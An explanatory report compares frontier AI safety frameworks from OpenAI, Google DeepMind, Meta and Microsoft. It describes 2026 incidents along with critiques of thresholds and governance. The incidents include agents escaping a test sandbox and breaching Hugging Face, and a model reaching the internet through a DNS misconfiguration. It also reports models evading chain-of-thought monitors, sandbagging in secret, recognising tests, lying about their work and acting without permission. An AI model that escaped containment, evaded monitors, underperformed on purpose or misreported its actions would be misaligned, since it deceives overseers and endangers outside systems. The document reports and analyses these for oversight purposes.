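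| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's self-improvement thresholds are far apart. Part of OpenAI's Critical definition is achieving a generation of model improvement five times as fast as in 2024. OpenAI's example is a step like the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. Anthropic uses a different baseline, but a developer moving at two or three times its old speed would have passed Anthropic's threshold of a doubling and still be well short of OpenAI's fivefold speedup. For self-improvement at the High level, OpenAI requires only better security. The other two categories also require safeguards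 against misuse before release, and cybersecurity requires safeguards against misaligned models before large-scale internal use.

OpenAI begins with automated tests that have preset score thresholds. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it, and treat the result as a lower bound. The scores go into a Capabilities Report. If the evidence is unclear, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. OpenAI then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence rather than deciding automatically from the scores.

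If the model has crossed a threshold, a second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguard against each, and how well those safeguards work. OpenAI might argue that malicious users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitors would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people are allowed to use it. OpenAI must separately consider whether the model could cause the harm on its own initiative.

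OpenAI requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but doesn't attach a number to that phrase. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another forum critique, calls the High standard "super vague" and complains that readers can't tell what level of assurance would be enough. This criticism is hard to answer because OpenAI lists sensible measures, such as bounties for jailbreaks and targets for how fast its staff respond, but calls them illustrations and never gives a pass mark. Two careful reviewers could read the same Safeguards Report and disagree about whether it met the standard.

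### Who recommends and who decides

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews both reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and reverse the decision.

OpenAI says its leadership can act without the group, which can't "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The chief executive can therefore choose his advisers, overrule them and accept any remaining risk, and only the board committee can stop him. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report suspected violations.

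Another clause allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

If a rival released a model that helped novices make biological weapons and had no safeguards, almost any safeguard would make OpenAI "more protective" than that rival. The condition about overall risk would then be the main constraint on OpenAI, and it would be weakest when the rival had done the most damage, because one more source of dangerous help would add relatively little risk.

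### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were running an unreleased OpenAI model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do, as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted.

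OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, judging from later tests, the safeguards already on the company's public products would have prevented the incident. If so, OpenAI had adequate safeguards but hadn't applied them to its own research.

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework attaches most of its duties to deployment. It covers agents used only by OpenAI's staff if the agents are a substantial advance, and OpenAI can choose to assess a model partway through training if it forecasts a severe risk. High security controls apply during development, but OpenAI wrote them mostly with intruders and untrustworthy insiders in mind. The testing rules call for a version of the model that seldom refuses, so a model may be at its most dangerous while it is being tested.

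OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to evaluations and to all frontier reinforcement learning (RL) runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded incident with the new system switched on. The system raised an alert around 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was an easy test, because OpenAI built the system after studying the attack, but 30 hours is a wide margin.

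### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists its first steps. The company paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, isolated the test environments, and began monitoring Astra wherever it acted as an agent, including in training.

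By 1 September OpenAI had moved from "cannot rule out" to a firm designation. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test it also found and used two zero-days, flaws not yet known to the software's makers.

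Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the host computer as soon as someone opened a particular web file. In the operating system, it started with an ordinary account and gained full control.

One of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical includes the phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the examples OpenAI published come from only a handful, so the company could probably have argued for a while that Astra hadn't crossed the threshold. It chose the more cautious reading, even though this caused delays and extra work.

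Version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI halted only part of the work. It held back the largest training runs and continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls. It announced the Critical designation in the same post that declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, so the formal designation never led to a complete halt.

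OpenAI also wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not do so. *Path to Astra* gives the public account of what a Critical model needs. Safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra to attack well-protected systems, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes without permission. These goals are reasonable, but they include no measurable standard that outsiders could have checked before the launch.

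The results that OpenAI published show a clear improvement over Sol:

- In tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.
- In tests that tempted the models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task, Sol made an attempt 56 per cent of the time without its production safeguards. Astra never did.

A refusal rate of 91.5 per cent wouldn't be enough without other safeguards. If an attacker made five attempts, each with an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.915⁵, or about 36 per cent. This figure is only illustrative, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring to catch what the model fails to refuse.

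OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with its strongest cyber abilities restricted. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* explains that ordinary users could use it to review code for security flaws but not to create exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced abilities first, and members of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defensive security work, were to get them later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards could mistakenly block legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

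OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, a result that counts against OpenAI's own case. Reviewers look for bad intentions in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Astra controls what it writes there better than Sol does and reveals less that is incriminating. When researchers told it to underperform on tests in secret, it went undetected. It could also sometimes evade the internal monitors when they asked it to carry out sabotage.

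These were mostly experiments in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol. But chain-of-thought monitoring is one of the main safeguards against unauthorised actions, and it became less reliable in the first model that needed Critical safeguards. Secret underperformance on tests would matter less for cybersecurity, where Astra had already reached the top level, than for biology and self-improvement, where OpenAI still needs tests to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

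### The pauses, and a model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times in 2026, and news reports often ran the pauses together.

| What OpenAI paused | Why | How long |
|---|---|---|
| RL training of its latest models for release | The Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| Its largest planned frontier RL run | The same | Until 28 August |
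| Astra work in environments below the new security standard | Possible Critical cyber capabilities | From 7 August until each environment met the standard |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet on 20 September | 11 days |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new monitors in OpenAI's August measures inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and add about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work they monitor. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

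The September incident tested this system. A model exploited a mistake in the settings for DNS, the internet's address system, and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the isolation had failed again within three months of the Hugging Face incident, even though OpenAI had tightened it. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI has also built a central switch, called Control Room, that can stop any research job within 35 seconds.

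In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons. She said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business. OpenAI hopes to train later GPT-6 models from the same base.

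The reasons for this decision and the September pause concerned how a model behaved, whereas OpenAI's thresholds measure what a model can do. Version 2 considers behaviour mainly when OpenAI judges the safeguards of a model that has already crossed a threshold. A framework made only of capability thresholds might not have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, which could have been less safe to release than its predecessor without being more capable.

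### The dispute over the preparedness team

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face incident. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper said that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. It also said that OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of a sale of shares to the public.

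OpenAI denied the Financial Times report, which the newspaper did not withdraw. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the research leaders for all three tracked areas report to Jain.

The two accounts agree that separate leaders handle separate risks, but differ on whether a preparedness team still exists around those leaders, which outsiders can't check. Version 2 assigns the formal duties to the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leadership and the board committee, so a reorganisation lower down wouldn't obviously breach the framework. It could still matter in practice, because a single team is more likely to notice a danger that spans categories, such as a model that uses its hacking skills to escape a biology test.

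### Safety cases and the promised rewrite

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Its stated reason, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, was that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that dated largely from 2023. OpenAI said it was tightening its standards generally, not only because of Hugging Face.

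OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by the start of December 2026. The Frontier Governance Framework predates the incident and does not replace the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI (2026) introduced it, the company wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing its most serious risks. OpenAI has so far described its new practices in separate posts.

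The most important new practice is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before. OpenAI also wrote that it was working on a framework to codify these practices. Control Room already enforces part of the idea by requiring an approved safety case for any research job in which a model acts as an agent.

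OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), of 18 November, describes three stages, with a safety review before a model moves to the next:

1. In research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in a sandbox with no live internet access. It doesn't yet trust the model's alignment, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring.
2. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* notes that it can then reach more of the internet, as well as the company's Slack messages and code, so OpenAI depends more on alignment, system controls and real-time monitoring.
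3. In external deployment, the model becomes available to customers.

This fills much of the gap that Hugging Face exposed, because OpenAI now has to judge a model's safeguards before anyone outside the company, or most people inside it, can use the model. It's less clear who does the judging. OpenAI writes that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations and that the board committee oversees them, whereas under version 2 the group reviews every deployment within the framework's scope. Until OpenAI publishes the new framework, readers can't tell whether the group will have to approve each stage or will only see the cases referred to it.

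Outsiders will be able to check some of this. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it cannot request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

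At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the whole industry adopt limits similar to the framework's thresholds. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the limits would apply to how far AI can exceed human abilities. A company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a limit. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the limits.

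OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability the model gives to each actual next token)

A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and nobody has to predict which abilities will be dangerous. But it can't show whether a model has learned to write exploits or design pathogens, which the Tracked Categories are meant to cover. Pachocki accepts that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

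## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To set a CCL, it identifies the foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimum capabilities a model would need for that harm to occur. It also sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL, so that it has time to prepare before a model reaches it.

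Google DeepMind published the latest version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, on 17 April 2026. It still appears to be in force, since Google assessed its newest flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, against the framework's levels in October.

### The levels

Version 3.0, from September 2025, had separate sets of levels for misuse, machine-learning research and development (ML R&D), and misalignment. Version 3.1 merges the last two. Google DeepMind (2025) had focused the Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) in version 3.0 on the most critical threats. Version 3.1 adds lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which cover some of the threats below the CCLs, where the harm is "significant" but not "severe".

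| Risk | Type of level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Tracked | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that do significant harm | None stated |
| CBRN weapons | Critical | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Critical | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
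| Harmful manipulation | Critical, exploratory | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Misalignment | Tracked | Understands its situation and evades oversight well enough that it might significantly undermine human control | None stated |
| ML R&D acceleration | Critical | Has already helped make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Level 3 |
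| ML R&D automation | Critical | Fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Level 4 |

Google's framework doesn't define "severe" or "significant", so a reader can't tell how bad an attack would have to be to qualify as either. OpenAI gives a rough scale for severe harm, such as thousands of deaths.

The framework includes two ML R&D levels because faster AI research could weaken society's ability to manage every other risk from AI. Google can assess these levels partly by looking at how much AI has sped up its own work, since it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. It can't assess misuse this way, because attackers may try much harder than its testers to get dangerous help from a model.

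### From a threat to a decision

In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind explains how it sets and applies the CCL for CBRN weapons. It looks for scenarios in which the model could plausibly help someone do severe harm, drawing on published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own specialists' judgement. It then estimates the harm in each scenario, mainly to decide which ones deserve the most attention. It calls these estimates highly uncertain because there is little historical data.

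A model reaches the CCL if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. For a single scenario:

additional expected harm = (probability with the model − probability without generative AI) × size of the harm

Suppose a model raised the yearly probability of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. The additional expected harm would be 20 deaths a year. It is unclear from Google's wording whether "severe" describes the 10,000 deaths or the 20, so a model could reach the level under one reading but not the other.

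Google applies the level in five steps:

1. Before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, it runs "early warning evaluations" for the threats it has identified. Testers give the model tools and extra computing power, since attackers might do the same.
2. If the model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan.
3. If the model has reached the CCL, Google develops safeguards, such as safety training, monitoring and checks on users' identity. It tests them and writes a safety case for why the remaining risk is acceptable.
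4. An internal governance body decides whether to accept that risk before the release goes ahead.
5. After the release, Google may revise the safety case in response to incidents or other new evidence.

Google repeats the full assessment of a model only when an update brings meaningful new abilities that could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Setting the alert threshold below the CCL is useful because a model could otherwise pass the CCL between assessments. However, Google can respond to an alert by moving the threshold if it judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL. This makes sense if the original threshold was too cautious, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether Google had moved it for that reason or because the threshold was inconvenient.

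### Harmful manipulation

Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in version 3.0, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Google is concerned that people could use a highly manipulative model to do harm on a large scale. It calls the Critical Capability Level (CCL) for manipulation exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, and Google may change the level substantially.

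Google argues that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself, so it recommends against security measures that would seriously hold back innovation. OpenAI probably dropped persuasion from its framework for similar reasons, but Google kept its threshold and tests for manipulation.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 11 pages to the assessment against the manipulation CCL, compared with about five for CBRN weapons and two for cybersecurity. Google appears to have taken the manipulation tests seriously, although page counts don't measure their quality.

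### Misalignment

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* included misalignment levels for illustration only and gave no criteria for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 replaces them with a working threshold, the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL. Situational awareness is a model's ability to discover and use details of its surroundings, and stealth is its ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the TCL if it has enough of both that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control.

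Once a model reaches this level, Google periodically assesses the risk, including from sensitive internal uses such as automating AI research or building security systems. If the risk is too high, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought.

Google requires safety cases only for CCLs, and stealth has only a TCL, so a model that was excellent at evading oversight but mediocre at AI research would never need a safety case for misalignment. Google can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. Much of the evidence would have to come from behavioural tests, and a model with high situational awareness may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

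### Security levels

Google takes its security levels from RAND, an American research organisation, whose scale matches protection for model weights to kinds of attacker. In version 3.1, Google added its own Level 2+, which builds on RAND's Level 2 with protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The measures may include background checks, reviews of training data for tampering, and staff who look for intruders around the clock. At Level 3, Google may also prevent anyone from gaining access alone, and at Level 4 it may isolate the weights further and strengthen its data centres.

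The security level Google recommends for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks looks too low. Google acknowledges that well-resourced states might want such a model but still recommends only Level 2+. It argues that defenders could use AI too, that society would adapt, and that stronger security would slow innovation too much. But defenders would need time to find and fix flaws, while a state that stole the weights could start looking for targets immediately.

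Google adopts RAND's security goals but not necessarily the concrete measures RAND lists. A reader who knows that a model has Level 3 security therefore can't tell exactly which protections Google has put in place.

### What Google promises and what it only recommends

| Subject | What Google commits to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release | It may skip this for small, low-risk releases |
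| External release | Approval by a governance body if the model has reached a CCL or TCL | How much risk is acceptable |
| Internal use | The same approval for high-risk uses, if the model has reached an ML R&D or misalignment level | No equivalent rule for the misuse levels |
| Security | Security that it judges adequate | Whether to meet the recommended level |
| Outside involvement | Nothing firm | It consults outside experts "as needed" and "aims" to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |
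| Revision | A review of the framework at least once a year | Whether to change anything afterwards |

The security levels are recommendations to the whole industry. Google can accept a lower level if it judges its existing protection adequate, for example because that protection matches what other companies use for similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. Security is the only condition Google sets for continuing to develop a model that has reached a CCL, so it has a great deal of freedom during development. The rules on other safeguards apply to release and high-risk internal use.

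Google addresses the recommendations to everyone because it thinks they would do little good if only some companies followed them. But letting a company settle for matching its rivals creates a risk that no company will act first, as does Anthropic's rule on competitors.

For misuse risks, Google measures uplift against a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI, but it can consider what other public models already offer when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google could therefore find that a model gives novices serious help with a weapon and still release it, partly because a rival's equally capable model has weaker safeguards. For ML R&D risks, Google can make this comparison when it judges security, but its framework doesn't list the comparison among the reasons for accepting weaker safeguards on release.

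It is also unclear who makes these decisions. Google writes that "the appropriate governance function" must approve a release but never identifies that body or its members. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, published in the newsletter frontierrisk, describes the new version as an improvement overall, particularly because of the TCLs and Level 2+, but calls the governance section thin and criticises Google for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. The criticism is fair, because Google calls its governance structure "well-established and comprehensive" but gives almost no details that would let readers verify this.

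### From a cyber alert to Gemini 4 Argon

Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the CCL. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which followed in February 2026, had stronger cyber abilities. It also reached the alert threshold but did not provide the uplift required for the CCL, according to a passage from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) quoted by the policy-analysis site ConductAtlas. Google therefore had at least seven months' warning before it announced Argon on 30 September.

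Google published a 217-page safety report on Argon alongside a 14-page model card. According to thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the report's summary states that Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three thresholds:

- the CCL for cyberattacks
- the CCL for CBRN weapons, because of the biological information the model can provide
- the TCL for stealth and situational awareness.

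The word "approaching" makes the summary hard to interpret. A model that approaches a CCL should set off an alert, but Google has to write a safety case only for a model that reaches one. thezvi takes the summary to mean that Argon may have crossed the thresholds, and calls the report's table of them "very sloppy and confusing". The wording is even more awkward for stealth, because Google can't rule out that Argon is approaching a level at which Google couldn't rule out a loss of control. Google added safeguards without waiting for certainty.

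Google released Gemini 4 Argon in two stages. Gulf News' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon AI model for developers, businesses* (2026) reports that early testers and trusted cybersecurity defenders got the model first, the defenders through the Fairwind Program. Developers, businesses and paying subscribers followed on 13 October. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, announced that trusted defenders and Google's own teams would get a version without cyber guardrails.

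This approach fits the framework, which lets Google consider the size of a release and doesn't require safeguards against misuse by Google's own staff beyond the usual background checks and access restrictions. The unrestricted version could help defenders find flaws before attackers do, but its safety depends heavily on how well Google vets its users and protects their accounts.

For everyone else, Google uses three layers of protection against jailbreaks, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*. The first analyses the request and the conversation around it. The second uses components inside the model to detect dangerous requests that look harmless. The third monitors the model's reasoning and can stop a conversation that becomes dangerous. A separate monitor reads an agent's actions and chain of thought for signs of misalignment.

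That last monitor may be less reliable than it looks. thezvi reports that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often defeat monitoring when it has a reason to, though doing so worsens its performance on hard tasks. Google avoids training Argon directly against its monitors, since this could teach a model to hide its intentions. Argon is also much better than earlier models at recognising tests, although it isn't clear how much this affected the results. In reasoning that thezvi quotes, Argon rejects a "compiler hijack" because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". Avoiding the hijack was right, but this reason would have less influence on the model if it thought nobody was watching.

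On ML R&D, Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. METR found far more acceleration at Anthropic. Google DeepMind may be getting less help from its models, but the two results aren't directly comparable, and Google DeepMind assessed itself.

The Argon report also includes broad new assessments of loss-of-control risks and the model's alignment. In thezvi's view, such assessments work if a company has a strong safety culture and fail completely if its leaders only want to look safe. He considers the practical decisions by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reasonable so far, but complains that none of them will commit to anything. He also accuses Google of changing which older models it uses from one comparison to the next so that Argon always comes out ahead.

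### The AI Principles and the yearly report

Google DeepMind uses the framework alongside Google's AI Principles, which guide the company's overall safety practices. Google also publishes an annual progress report on responsible AI. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) presents the report as an account of how the company applies the principles to its products and research.

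These documents cover many harms that the framework leaves out. In the yearly report, Google (2026) describes content safety policies and a Prohibited Use Policy on child safety, dangerous content, sexual content, medical information and other subjects. One rule for Gemini bans medical advice that contradicts the scientific or medical consensus. A model that gave thousands of people bad advice about their medication could break this rule without coming near a CCL.

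Google tests for some of these harms before releasing a model. The Argon report includes results on child sexual abuse material, answers about physical and mental health, and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Hallucination rates fell by more than two thirds. According to the model card, Argon's results in adversarial testing "satisfied required launch thresholds". Ordinary harms can therefore delay a release at Google too, although readers can't tell from that phrase how many failures would be too many.

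## The frameworks of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and smaller developers

Nine more developers have published frameworks, which vary widely in design. Meta, Microsoft and xAI have replaced their original versions, while Amazon still appears to use its first.

| Developer | Latest version | What triggers extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, April 2026 | The model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe that Meta has described in advance |
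| Microsoft | *Frontier Governance Framework*, February 2026 | A high or critical rating for a tracked capability |
| Amazon | *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, February 2025 | The model reaches one of three capability thresholds |
| xAI | *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, June 2026 | xAI judges a risk unacceptable under its own criteria |

### Meta: starting from the catastrophe

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* first names the outcomes the company wants to prevent. It then describes threat scenarios, or ways each outcome could happen, and the abilities a model would need to help bring them about. Meta argues that a framework built on outcomes should last longer because catastrophes change less than models do.

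Meta's framework includes an outcome only if it is plausible, catastrophic, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI uses almost the same tests, but Meta includes mass fraud, which OpenAI doesn't track. In Meta's scenario, AI picks the victims, grooms them and launders the money at a scale criminals can't afford today. Criminals already run such scams, but Meta counts the greater scale and lower cost as net new.

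Another of Meta's cybersecurity outcomes shows how it gets from a catastrophe to a decision:

1. The outcome is that someone uses AI to find and reliably exploit critical unknown flaws in popular software, causing mass casualties or major financial loss.
2. In the threat scenario, the model finds flaws that would take a team of human experts at least a month, and does so far faster or more cheaply.
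3. The model would need to be able to find and exploit flaws in large, real codebases.
4. Meta starts with simple hacking puzzles that have one target and few defences. If the model solves fewer than 75 per cent in every category, with ten attempts at each puzzle, Meta rates the risk "moderate or lower".
5. If the model does better than that in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high", blocks the deployment and moves on to realistic tasks. One result that would confirm the rating is a working demonstration that the model can exploit a critical flaw in widely used software.
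6. Meta then tightens access to the weights and deploys the model only if safeguards bring the risk back down to moderate or lower. It also studies whether attackers or defenders would gain more, and may consider giving defenders access first.

The first test is more cautious than it sounds because it allows ten attempts. If the puzzles were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that succeeded on only 13 per cent of attempts would reach the limit, since 1 − 0.87¹⁰ is about 0.75.

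Meta rates each planned deployment separately. If it plans to publish a model's weights, it assumes that attackers will retrain the model, so its testers retrain it too. The same model could be rated moderate risk inside WhatsApp and high risk as a download.

For loss of control, Meta looks at two things people currently rely on: judging a model's safety before deployment and monitoring its behaviour afterwards. It doesn't try to list the possible disasters. One test is whether a model can carry out a second, conflicting task without doing noticeably worse at its main one. Meta is also studying physical autonomy, for which it has no thresholds yet. It suggests a first test in which the model must fly a simulated drone from down the street and land it on a chosen piece of furniture.

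### What Meta changed in 2026

In the original version, from February 2025, a model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning that the model was the essential factor. The high and moderate thresholds depended on how much uplift the model gave. The Future of Life Institute objected that the "uniquely enable" trigger was too high and that it was unclear who made the decisions.

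Meta has addressed both complaints. The high and critical thresholds now both depend mainly on whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which means being a material factor. Suppose a group could make a weapon in three years without the model and in six months with it. The model wouldn't have met the old standard for critical, because it isn't essential. Under the new wording, it is critical if it could give that help while Meta was still developing it, for example because thieves had copied the weights. Meta has also named its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk as the people in charge. They set the rating and decide whether the safeguards are good enough, so there is little separation between the two judgements.

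Meta's prescribed responses have changed less in practice than their new, weaker labels suggest. For critical models, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations", and for high-risk ones, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". But in the original wording, as quoted by METR, Meta promised to stop only if a critical risk couldn't be mitigated, and it still won't continue developing a critical model until it has shown that the safeguards work.

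Meta promises to protect the weights of critical-risk models only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Oddly, it attaches no such condition to high-risk models, so the exception weakens the security rules for the models whose theft would do the most damage.

Meta now also publishes a report on each major release. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced the first such report, on Muse Spark, and said the model lacked the autonomy to pose loss-of-control risks.

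### Microsoft: four ratings and two rulebooks

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its name with a later OpenAI document, covers five capabilities: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Microsoft added the last two in February 2026 and hasn't yet set thresholds for them.

Microsoft first screens its most advanced models for six general abilities, including scientific reasoning and software engineering, which it regards as precursors to dangerous abilities. It repeats this screening at several stages of training and before deployment. If a model shows frontier-level ability, Microsoft examines it more closely and rates it on each capability. General tests could miss a model trained narrowly on virology, and Microsoft plans to test more directly for dangerous capabilities as methods improve.

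| Rating | CBRN weapons | Advanced autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Doesn't answer, or gives only public information | Completes a few basic tasks, such as software work that takes a person under an hour |
| Medium | Gives an expert some help with a known threat | Completes software tasks of a few hours, but needs people to fix complex errors |
| High | Meaningfully helps an expert with a new threat, or a moderately skilled person with a known one | Completes several days' general work and corrects its own errors, or does nearly all coding at expert level |
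| Critical | Meaningfully helps an expert with a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for a low-skilled person | Fully automates AI R&D at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

Microsoft can deploy a model rated low or medium. If the rating is high or critical, it must add safeguards that bring the rating down to medium or lower. If it can't, it pauses development and deployment. Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision.

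The scale works better for weapons than for autonomy. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens gives an attacker less help, so better refusals can reasonably lower its CBRN rating. But customers want models that can complete several days' work alone, and Microsoft doesn't explain how safeguards would lower such a model's autonomy rating to medium without making it much less useful.

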